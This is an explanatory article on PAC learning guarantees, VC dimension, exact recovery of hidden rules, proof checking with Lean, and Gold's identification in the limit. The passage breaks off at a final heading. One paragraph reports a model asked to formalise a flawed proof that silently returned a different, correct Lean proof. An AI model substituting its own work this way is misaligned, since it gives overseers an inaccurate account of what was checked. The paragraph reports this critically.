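# What PAC learning guarantees imply about recovering a hidden rule from finite examples

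## The learning problem and the PAC guarantee

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, is a mathematical framework for analyzing how well a learner can do with a limited number of examples. The learner receives cases with the correct answers attached, picks a rule that fits them, and applies the rule to new cases. The theory limits how often the rule will be wrong. It rarely shows whether the learner has found the rule that produced the answers, because a learner can meet the PAC standard with a different rule.

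An input is whatever the learner has to classify, and its label is the correct answer, here always positive or negative. The target rule is the unknown function that gives each input its label. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules the learner considers possible, fixed before any data arrive. Training inputs are drawn independently from a probability distribution over inputs, called the data distribution, D. The learner knows H but knows neither D nor the target. A problem is realizable if the target is in H, and every problem is realizable until the last part of this section.

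The disagreement region of two rules is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. The error rate of a learned rule is the probability that D assigns to the disagreement region between that rule and the target, which is the chance of a wrong answer on one fresh input. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) requires that, given two small numbers ε and δ, the learner must produce a rule with error rate at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in H and every data distribution. In the name "probably approximately correct", "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" refers to δ, the failure probability, which allows for an unlucky training sample.

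### A cut-off between 0 and 1

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the target rule labels a number positive if it is at or above a cut-off c and negative otherwise. The hypothesis class contains every cut-off in the interval. *Introduction to the PAC Model* (Vaughan, 2011) uses height as an example, where c is the height at which a person starts to count as tall.

Suppose the inputs 0.08, 0.31 and 0.44 are negative examples and 0.52, 0.77 and 0.93 are positive. Cut-offs of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.5193 all fit these six examples. The version space is the set of rules in H that fit every example so far, which here consists of all cut-offs above 0.44 and up to 0.52. More data will shrink it, but no finite sample of this kind can reduce it to a single rule, because the largest negative example is always strictly below the smallest positive one and infinitely many real numbers lie between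 them.

The learner can still do well. Let it always guess the smallest positive example it has seen, or 1 if it has seen none, and call the guess h. Since h cannot lie below c, the learner errs only on inputs from c up to h, and only by calling a positive input negative. Now mark off a strip that starts at c and runs upward until it holds probability ε under D. If even one training example lands in the strip, h lies no higher than that example and the error rate is at most ε. The learner therefore fails only when all m training examples miss the strip. Each misses with probability at most 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so the chance that all of them miss is at most

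(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

This is at most δ when m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, 461 examples are enough. If the inputs above c have total probability less than ε, no such strip exists, but then no guess above c can have an error rate over ε.

The argument holds for any distribution D and does not require h to equal c. Under a uniform distribution, the probability that any of the examples lands exactly on c is zero. The learner therefore almost surely chooses the wrong cut-off, whether it sees 461 examples or 461 million, but it still satisfies the PAC guarantee.

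A cleverer learner could not manage with many fewer examples. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) established a lower bound for any hypothesis class with at least three rules, which Hanneke gives as ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). At these settings that is 456 examples, so the simple learner is within five of the best possible. Vaughan analyses a different learner, which guesses the midpoint of the gap between the two kinds of example. The midpoint can err on either side of c, so the proof needs an example in a strip on each side, and the sufficient sample size rises to ln(2/δ)/ε, or 530. Yet under a uniform distribution, the midpoint learner has about half the average error of the simple one. The sample sizes in this theory come from proofs that must cover every distribution, so they are a poor guide to which of two learners will do better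 on a particular one.

### Counting the rules

The strip argument used the geometry of a line. A cruder argument works for any finite hypothesis class. Call a rule bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A given bad rule agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and so it survives m independent examples with probability at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The chance that at least one of them survives is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm), by adding up the separate chances. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

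m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The result is slightly stronger than the definition requires. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule left in the version space has error rate at most ε, so the guarantee holds whichever one the learner picks.

An AND-rule over 20 yes/no variables labels an example positive when every condition on its list holds, for instance "variable 3 is yes and variable 8 is no". Each variable can be on the list as it stands, be on it negated, or be left off, which makes 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 22. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 2,658 examples, and doubling the number of rules would add about 70 more. Twenty yes/no variables have a little over a million possible settings, so the guarantee holds after the learner has seen at most about a quarter of one percent of them.

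The required number of examples is small almost entirely because H contains only AND-rules. If H contained every possible function of the 20 variables, the same formula would give about 73 million examples, about 70 times the number of possible inputs. A tighter bound would not solve the problem, because when every function is a candidate, the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the labels it has not seen. Only an assumption made before seeing the data can connect the two.

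### VC dimension

Counting the rules in a class gives no useful bound when the class is infinite, yet 461 examples are enough to learn the cut-offs, which form an infinite class. The number of examples needed depends instead on how freely the class can label a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of marking them positive or negative, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

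Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single number either way but can never label the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative. Blumer and colleagues work out several other cases. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. Unions of finitely many intervals, with no limit on how many, have infinite VC dimension, because they can shatter sets of any finite size. For a finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of |H|, since shattering d inputs takes 2^d different rules.

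The central theorem of the same paper is that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theorem also gives an explicit sample size that is sufficient for any learner that always picks a rule in H that fits the data. For cut-offs at ε = δ = 0.01, this general formula gives 8,276 examples, while the direct argument gives 461. General bounds like this one are usually larger because they use no information about the class except its VC dimension.

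Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989) proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that learning a class of VC dimension d takes at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, however much computing power the learner has. Their proof takes d inputs that the class shatters, gives one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and splits the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains only about (d − 1)/4 draws of these rare inputs on average, so it often misses at least half of them. Because the class allows every possible labelling of the d inputs, the learner can only guess the labels of those it missed. When it misses at least half of the rare inputs, it guesses wrong on half of those on average, which gives an average error rate of at least 2ε.

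Together with the earlier lower bound of roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, this means a learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. For decades the best general upper bounds exceeded this by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke removed the factor with a learner that trains many rules on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, observed that the number of sub-samples had kept Hanneke's algorithm from having much practical impact, and proved that bagging, a textbook method that takes a vote among rules trained on random resamples of the data, achieves the same rate. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, reduced the vote to three rules, each trained on its own third of the sample.

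These results establish how the number of examples needed grows, but provide little information about how large it is. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's proof has a constant of ten million, so for the cut-off problem at ε = δ = 0.01 their formula gives about 5.6 billion examples.

The voting learners may also return a rule outside H, because a majority vote among rules in H need not belong to H. For example, three AND-rules that each test one variable ("variable 1 is yes", "variable 2 is yes", "variable 3 is yes") combine into "at least two of the three are yes", which no AND-rule expresses. A learner with the best possible guarantee on its error rate may therefore return a rule that cannot be the target, since the problem assumes the target is in H.

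### What the guarantee covers

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the draw of the training sample, so it describes the procedure before the data arrive. An unrepresentative sample might have all 461 examples far from the cut-off, and the learner would then return a poor guess with no sign of the error. Because the learner has no access to D, it cannot calculate how much probability lies in the gap between 0.44 and 0.52. That gap looks narrow on the number line but may contain most future cases.

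The error rate is an average over D, so bounding it by ε does not determine where the errors lie. The cut-off learner's errors all lie just above c. In general, a guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows both a rule that is occasionally wrong across all kinds of input and a rule that is wrong every time on one kind that makes up 1% of cases.

The PAC guarantee also does not certify the label of any single input. Suppose the learner in the six-example case has guessed a cut-off of 0.52 and so labels the next input, 0.47, negative. Because the target is fixed, that label is either right or wrong, and ε is not the probability that it is wrong. For an input of 0.3, the negative label is certain to be right, because every cut-off in the version space gives that label and the target is one of them. This certainty follows from realizability and the version space, and does not depend on the PAC bound. Assurance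 would be more useful for inputs on which the surviving rules disagree, but for those the guarantee still bounds only the average error over the input distribution.

"Every data distribution" means that D may be anything, provided that the training inputs and the future inputs both come from it. Suppose the target cut-off is 0.500, the learned one is 0.505, and the training inputs were uniform. The error rate on uniform inputs is 0.005, which is within ε = 0.01. If the future inputs all fall between 0.500 and 0.505, the learned rule misclassifies all of them. However, if no set of inputs becomes more than ten times as probable as it was in training, the error rate grows at most tenfold. Without some such limit on the distribution shift, a small ε does not bound the error rate in the new setting.

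Even when all the assumptions hold, a rule with an error rate of 0.01 will probably make at least one mistake on 100 independent inputs from D. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It makes one error on average, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. For a 99% chance of getting all 100 right, the rule needs an error rate of about 0.0001, which raises the cut-off learner's bound from 461 examples to 46,052. When a single mistake in the run would be disastrous, the relevant number is the error rate multiplied by the length of the run.

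### When the target lies outside the class

All of this assumed that H contains the target. Suppose instead that inputs are uniform and the true rule is "positive between 0.3 and 0.6", while the learner still considers only cut-offs. Its best choice is a cut-off at 1, which labels practically everything negative and is wrong 30% of the time, however much data the learner has. The version space may also become empty. For example, no cut-off fits a negative at 0.2, a positive at 0.4 and a negative at 0.8. In this non-realizable setting, which the literature calls agnostic, exact recovery by a rule from H is impossible.

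The guarantee that replaces the PAC one is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in H. A learner can therefore satisfy it and still be wrong 31% of the time. This guarantee also requires more examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) gives the optimal rates for both settings, and the agnostic rate has ε² in the denominator where the realizable rate has ε. For the AND-rules, a standard counting argument gives a sample size of about 545,000 instead of 2,658, if the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample.

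The change from one rate to the other is gradual. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose excess error over the best rule in H, after n examples, is at most a constant times

√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where L* is the error rate of that best rule. If L* is zero the first term vanishes and the realizable rate returns. A class that nearly contains the target therefore costs little more than one that does.

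The agnostic theory also allows for random labels, where the same input may be positive one day and negative the next. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a fixed target outside H is easier to learn depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of inputs on which any two of its rules disagree. When the diameter is finite, a learner that memorises the labels it has seen can bring the number of examples needed back to order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors and a multiplier that grows with the diameter. Two different cut-offs disagree on infinitely many numbers, so learning with cut-offs still takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

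## Two rules that differ on very few inputs

The cut-off learner could not recover its target because infinitely many cut-offs fit any finite sample. When the number of possible inputs is finite, exact recovery is possible because a learner could see every input with its label. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which random examples almost never allow exact recovery. Each input is a string of d bits (zeros and ones). The left half of the string is one binary number and the right half is another. The hypothesis class contains just two rules. The at-least rule labels the string positive when the left number is at least as large as the right one, and the greater-than rule does so only when the left number is larger.

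The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. Each left number has exactly one right number equal to it, so 2^(d/2) of the 2^d strings are equal pairs, a fraction of 2^(−d/2). For two 32-bit numbers that is one string in 4,294,967,296. If the data distribution is uniform, the chance that a billion random examples include no equal pair at all is

(1 − 2^(−32))^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.233) ≈ 0.79.

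In that case both rules fit all billion examples, so the learner can't tell from the data which is correct. A single equal pair would show which one is, but the learner needs about 3 billion examples for a 50% chance of seeing such a pair and about 20 billion for a 99% chance.

This happens even though every input has the same probability, the two labels are about equally common, and both rules are simple linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each bit by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Here the weights are the place values of the bits, negated for the right number, so the sum is the left number minus the right number. The threshold is 0 for the at-least rule and 1 for the greater-than rule.

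The PAC guarantee does not help the learner choose between the two rules. The wrong rule has an error rate of 2^(−32), or about 0.00000000023, so for any larger ε both rules meet the guarantee without any examples. But the wrong rule fails on every pair of equal numbers. Suppose a bank's software must learn from random pairs of numbers to allow a withdrawal when the balance is at least the amount requested. If it learns the greater-than rule instead, it will refuse every customer who tries to close an account by withdrawing the full balance.

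### The lower bound

The same reasoning works for any hypothesis class H. Let γ be the smallest probability that two different rules in H disagree on a random input from D. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 1/(2γ) examples, every learner has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to return the target, for at least one target in H.

To prove it, take two rules h and h′ that disagree with probability γ. If all n training inputs fall outside their disagreement region, the labelled sample is the same whether the target is h or h′. The learner therefore returns the same rule in both cases, and that rule cannot equal both targets. So whenever the sample misses the region, the learner fails on at least one of the two, which gives

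P(failure when the target is h) + P(failure when the target is h′) ≥ (1 − γ)^n ≥ 1 − nγ.

The last step holds because (1 − γ)^n never falls below its tangent line at γ = 0. When n is less than 1/(2γ), the right-hand side is more than 1/2, so at least one of the two failure probabilities is more than 1/4. Extra computing power does not help the learner, and neither does making random choices, because the argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

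For two 32-bit numbers, 1/(2γ) is 2^31, or about 2.1 billion examples. With a billion examples, a learner's probabilities of failing on each of the two rules add up to at least 0.79, so one of them is at least 0.39. A learner that tosses a fair coin whenever both rules fit the examples fails with about that probability on each rule, and no learner does better in the worst case.

In an infinite class, the probability that two different rules disagree on an input can be arbitrarily close to zero. Then, for every sample size n, the proof applies to some pair of rules that are close enough, so no finite sample is enough to guarantee exact recovery. The cut-offs under a uniform distribution are an example.

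### When random examples are enough

Every wrong rule disagrees with the target with probability at least γ, so the earlier counting argument for finite classes gives an upper bound, with γ in place of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target is the only rule left in the version space once

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/γ.

The PAC guarantee gives exact recovery when ε is smaller than γ. For a fixed δ, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order ln|H|.

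The number of rules matters much less than how often the two most similar rules disagree. A parity rule picks some of the 64 bits and labels a string positive if an odd number of those bits are 1. There are 2^64 such rules, about 18 quintillion, but any two of them disagree on exactly half of all strings. Each random example therefore has a 1/2 chance of eliminating a given wrong rule, and 71 examples eliminate every wrong rule with probability above 99%. Telling apart just the at-least and greater-than rules with the same confidence takes 20 billion examples.

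Both bounds depend on the closest pair of rules in the class, but a particular target may differ from every other rule on many inputs. Take the AND-rules over 20 yes/no variables, with uniform inputs. A rule with conditions on all 20 variables and the same rule with one condition removed disagree on only one of the 1,048,576 inputs, so the lower bound for the class is over half a million examples. But the rule "variable 3 is yes and variable 8 is no" disagrees with every other AND-rule on at least an eighth of the inputs. If it is the target, 213 examples are enough for exact recovery with probability 0.99. The earlier bound for a 1% error rate was 2,658 examples because it applies to every distribution.

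### When every function is a candidate

If H contains every function on N inputs, then for each input it contains a function that differs from the target only there, so a learner can be sure of the target only after seeing all N inputs. Under a uniform distribution, that takes about N·ln N random draws. The general bounds are loose here, with a lower bound of N/2 and an upper bound of about 0.69·N².

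The no-free-lunch theorem shows that such a learner cannot even be approximately right. Suppose it sees at most N/2 examples, and a fair coin toss sets the target's label for each input. The labels of the unseen inputs are then independent of everything the learner has seen, so its predictions for them are wrong half the time on average. At least half the inputs are unseen, so its average error rate under a uniform distribution is at least 1/4. Since this is an average over all targets, at least one target must give the learner an average error rate of 1/4 or more.

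For that target, the error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Otherwise, it would be below 1/8 more than 6/7 of the time and at most 1 the rest of the time, so the average would be below 1/4. The hard target depends on the learner, and another learner may happen to guess it. But every learner has a hard target, and for 64-bit strings it remains hard until the learner has received more than 9 quintillion examples.

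### Learners that treat the two rules alike

The 1/(2γ) bound shows that each learner has trouble with some target, but it doesn't identify which one. A program that ignores its data and always returns the at-least rule never fails when that rule is the target. György and colleagues get a result about particular targets by considering learners with symmetries. A learner has label symmetry if flipping every label in the training data flips all its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the bits of every training input makes it learn the same rule with the bits reordered.

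Swapping the two halves of the string turns the rule "left is at least right" into "right is at least left". Flipping the labels then gives "right is less than left", which is the greater-than rule. A learner with both symmetries therefore has the same failure probability on the at-least and greater-than rules, provided that swapping the halves leaves the data distribution unchanged, as it does for a uniform one. The two probabilities add up to at least 1 − nγ, so with fewer than 2^31 examples the learner fails on each rule, including the at-least rule, with probability at least 1/4.

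Multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, have variable symmetry under the usual training methods. They also have label symmetry if the random starting weights of the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative. Transformers, the networks behind language models, keep track of position and so lack variable symmetry. But a newly initialised transformer treats all symbols alike, so we can exchange the 0s and 1s in a string instead of swapping its halves. Either change reverses the order of the two numbers. Flipping the labels then gives the greater-than rule again, so the same bound applies. This argument covers only networks that start from random weights, because a model already trained on a lot of text no longer treats 0 and 1 alike.

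A designer can avoid the bound by building in a preference, but the preference has to suit the task. György and colleagues point out that a system working with natural language has to be very flexible, so it probably has many symmetries, and each symmetry can add rules that the learner has to tell apart.

### Slow convergence

Training may not find the right rule even when the data exclude every wrong one. Language models learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on this loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

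Convergence can take a very long time. György and colleagues simulated training on small data sets for which the maximum-margin classifier is the at-least rule, and needed an exponential time scale to plot when the learner became exact. The range of weights required may explain this. A linear classifier that computes the at-least rule for 32-bit numbers must give the top bit of the right number more than a billion times the weight of its bottom bit, because each bit has to outweigh all the lower ones together. Mistakes in the smallest weights affect only pairs of numbers that are nearly equal, so the learner can be right about almost all pairs long before it is exact.

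On most data sets, the maximum-margin classifier is not the target. When György and colleagues drew examples at random from those nearest the boundary, the number needed to learn the target exactly grew exponentially with the number of bits. A teacher who picked the examples for this learner would need at most 2d + 2, or 130 for two 32-bit numbers.

### The argument for exact learning

György and colleagues conclude that researchers who want AI systems to reason reliably should stop optimizing average performance and aim for exact learning, which means learning a rule that is correct on all inputs. Dana Angluin introduced the term in 1988.

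György and colleagues start from the point that a deduction fails if any one of its steps is wrong. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) illustrates this with the strongest reasoning models it covers, whose error rate rose from about 0.04% on problems of depth three to 0.78% at depth seven. The developer of a general-purpose system also does not know what inputs its users will bring, so the system must do well on every distribution. Since a distribution can put all its probability on one input, the system must be right on every input. György and colleagues think developers already want this without saying so, because they add data and retrain whenever a new benchmark exposes a failure. This goal would be unattainable in image recognition, where only the data define the right answer, but in reasoning the rules are clear and formal systems already follow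 them without error.

György and colleagues drew their evidence that statistical training falls short from the models of the time, which had failed at word problems about family relations, at counting and at simple ciphers. GPT-4 had succeeded on 0.6% of a set of travel-planning tasks. They acknowledged that newer models often fixed the reported problems, but noted that people kept finding new ones of the same kind.

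The lower bound does not apply directly to these failures, because it assumes a learner that gets only random labelled inputs. A language model also reads explanations, and a learner that has read that "at least" includes equality does not need to see an equal pair. György and colleagues recommend teaching a procedure step by step. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) does this by encoding an algorithm's instructions in the training data, and proves that averaging and rounding the outputs of enough independently trained networks gives exact results with high probability. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to algorithms on graphs, for networks of infinite width.

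In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on recordings of an expert program doing schoolbook arithmetic. The recordings included every symbol the program read or wrote and every move it made. For binary addition, they used 25 recordings, with numbers of at most three digits. The trained networks added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues then extracted a finite table of rules from the networks and proved that it matches the expert program for numbers of any length.

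György and colleagues also answer the objection that present methods are working, and that larger models and more benchmarks may remove the remaining mistakes for all practical purposes. They reply that as societies give models more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They add that stating the goal would speed up progress even if the methods stayed the same. The reply about catastrophe is strongest where someone might deliberately look for the rare failure, because an error rate of 2^(−32) would be tolerable for most uses if mistakes happened only by chance.

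Another objection is that nobody could tell whether a learner had succeeded. Testing a network on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 18 quintillion trials. György and colleagues hope that formal verification and automated searches for failures will help, and they argue that the goal is worth pursuing even when nobody can confirm that a system has reached it.

György and colleagues also consider designs that limit the role of learning. In AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics, a learned model guides a search through formal proofs, so a bad guess slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong. They accept this, but object that it works only for problems that are already in symbolic form or easy to put into it. A second learned model could translate ordinary language into symbols, but it would have to be flawless. They cite a 2025 system whose translations were right 76% of the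 time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others.

### Checking the answer instead

That account dates from June 2025. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No human could read it all. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

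None of this requires Claude to have recovered an exact rule for reasoning. Suppose a model writes a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, independently each time, and a checker rejects the rest. After 459 attempts, there is a 99% chance of at least one valid proof. The model's errors use computing time, but no invalid proof gets through, however many it writes. György and colleagues had allowed for this when they discussed AlphaProof, but they could not have known how much such systems would achieve within a year and a half. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17.

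Models working without a checker still made mistakes in the same year. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Models also failed at much simpler tasks. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a list contained. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317 items and then failed abruptly, and no model's limit was above 627. A short counting program has no such limit, but the model has to copy the list into it correctly. When Dai and Fan asked two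 models to copy the list into a tool, both began to make errors after a few hundred items.

The checker has to be exact, so it can't simply be a second trained model. Suppose a learned checker accepts every valid proof and only one in a thousand invalid ones. If the problem is so hard that only one attempt in ten thousand is valid, about 91% of the proofs the checker accepts will be invalid. More attempts also give the system more chances to produce an invalid proof that the checker accepts.

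Even an exact checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim about a polynomial and a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, then asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so checking it did not test the argument they had supplied. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, including an estimate that uses four extra derivatives in the written paper where the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, though not quite the one in the paper.

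A proof can also cover every input to a program. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. A model that makes mistakes can therefore still produce an exact program. Similarly, a model could write a program to compare the two binary numbers and prove that it answers "positive" exactly when the left number is at least the right one. The program would then classify equal pairs correctly, even if the model had seen no examples of them. But someone has to put "at least" into the statement to be proved, and so must already know which of the two rules is the target. A learner without that knowledge can check a rule only against its labelled examples, and both rules fit a sample with no equal pairs.

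## Inferring a grammar from example sentences

In the problems so far, the learner saw both positive and negative examples. A child learning a first language mostly hears correct sentences, and adults rarely point out which strings of words are not sentences. In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner in this position could still recover the grammar exactly if it could listen forever.

In Gold's model, a language is a set of finite strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet, and those strings are its sentences. The target rule labels a string positive if it is a sentence of the target language. The learner knows the hypothesis class, which is a class of possible languages. A teacher presents the sentences of the target language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence appears at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language, and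 the teacher never reveals whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, for every such presentation, its guess is correct and never changes from some point on.

Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, illustrates the game with sets of whole numbers. The teacher presents 6 and then 18, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6. The next number, 60, fits that guess, but the one after it, 14, does not, so the learner switches to the even numbers. The next number, 1002, fits the new guess. If the target is the even numbers, the learner has already identified it but can't know this, because the next number might be 7.

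Some large classes are easy to identify. One is the class of all finite languages, for which the learner can always guess exactly the set of sentences it has seen. Because the language is finite, the learner eventually sees every sentence in it, and from then on the guess is right.

### Gold's theorem

Adding a single infinite language to that class makes identification impossible. Let A be the infinite language of all strings made only of the letter a: a, aa, aaa and so on. If a learner identifies every finite language, the teacher can make it fail on A as follows.

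1. Present "a" over and over. If this continued forever, it would be a complete presentation of the language {a}, so the learner must at some point guess {a}.
2. Then present "aa" over and over. The whole sequence, continued forever, would be a complete presentation of {a, aa}, so the learner must at some point guess {a, aa}.
3. Continue with "aaa" and each longer string in turn, moving on whenever the learner guesses the finite language that contains exactly the strings presented so far.

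The resulting sequence contains every sentence of A and nothing else, so it is a valid presentation of A. Yet the learner changes its guess infinitely many times and never settles on A. A learner that stops switching at some stage avoids this endless switching but fails on the finite language from that stage. The same argument works for any infinite language, because the teacher can introduce its sentences one by one.

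The difficulty comes from an infinite chain of languages, each contained in the next, together with the language that combines them all. More memory, more computing power or a cleverer strategy doesn't remove it. For example, if a learner falls back to a smaller language after 1,000 sentences in a row that don't require the larger one, the teacher can hold back each new sentence for more than 1,000 steps and make the learner fall back repeatedly. Johnson points out in *Gold's Theorem and cognitive science* that complicated grammar isn't the cause. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is trivial to learn, however complex the languages are, because the first sentence identifies the target.

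The regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, include A and every finite language, so no single learner can identify every regular language from positive examples. The abstract of Gold's 1967 paper, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, contrasts this with learning from a teacher who presents every string and labels it as a sentence or not. A learner can then identify even the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class. It can go down a list of the candidates and guess the first one that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong language ahead of the target disagrees with it on some string, so the learner will eventually see that string's label and rule the wrong language out.

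### Angluin's condition

With positive examples alone, a learner that goes down the list can get stuck on a language that is too large, since no sentence of the target will contradict it. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that this is essentially the only obstacle. A telltale for a language L is a finite set T of its sentences such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. A learning program can identify a class from positive examples if and only if some program can list the sentences of a telltale for each language in the class, given the language's position on the list.

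Telltales are enough because the learner can guess the first language on the list that contains every sentence so far and whose telltale has appeared in full. Suppose this guess is a wrong language L that comes before the target. L's telltale has appeared, so the target contains it and cannot be a proper subset of L. The target must therefore have a sentence outside L, and the teacher will eventually present that sentence, which rules out L. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually stops guessing any of them and settles on the target.

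Telltales are also necessary. If a learner identifies L, then after some finite sequence of L's sentences, no further sentences from L change its guess. Otherwise the teacher could keep finding sentences that change the guess, mix in the rest of L, and prevent the learner from ever settling. The sentences in that finite sequence form a telltale. If the class had a smaller language within L that contained them all, the teacher could start with the same sequence and continue with sentences from the smaller language. The learner would keep guessing L, because those sentences also belong to L.

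In Gold's class each finite language is its own telltale, but the infinite language A has none, because every finite set of its sentences is itself a language in the class. In Shafer's example, each language contains every positive whole number except one. The learner can identify the target by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. Adding the full set of positive whole numbers to the class makes identification impossible, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside infinitely many of the smaller languages.

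Children do recover from guessing grammars that allow too much. Shafer's examples include "goed" and "eated", which children stop using even though adults rarely correct them. A child who often hears "go" and almost never hears "goed" may take that absence as evidence against "goed". In Gold's model the absence is not evidence, because the teacher can withhold any sentence for as long as they like.

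### An exact answer with no deadline

The at-least and greater-than rules from the previous section illustrate Gold's guarantee. Every string that is positive under the greater-than rule is also positive under the at-least rule. A learner that sees only positive examples can therefore guess the greater-than rule until it meets an equal pair, then switch permanently to the at-least rule. This strategy identifies the target in the limit. But if the target is the at-least rule, the teacher may present any number of unequal pairs first, and the learner cannot tell whether its guess is right until an equal pair appears.

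If the positive examples instead come at random from a uniform distribution, the absence of equal pairs becomes evidence against the at-least rule. Under that rule for 32-bit numbers, about one positive example in 2.1 billion is an equal pair, so the chance of seeing none in 10 billion examples is less than 1%. The PAC guarantee relies on this kind of reasoning. It applies after a set number of examples, m, but it guarantees only that the learned rule is probably approximately correct on future inputs from the data distribution. Identification in the limit requires no distribution and ends in exact recovery, but it doesn't limit how wrong the guess may be after any particular number of examples.

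A class can be identifiable in the limit without being PAC learnable, or PAC learnable without being identifiable in the limit. The class of all finite languages is identifiable in the limit, but its members can label any finite set of strings in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. The class that contains the full set of whole numbers and every set with one number missing has VC dimension 1, so it is PAC learnable, but no learner can identify it in the limit from positive examples.

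The second case depends partly on the PAC learner's access to negative examples. If Gold's learner received labeled examples, it could guess the full set until it saw a negative example, which would be the missing number. Valiant's 1984 model was closer to Gold's in this respect. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, note that Valiant's learner received only positive examples, though it could also ask whether particular inputs were positive. They also note that it was never allowed to label a negative input positive.

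### Generating without identifying

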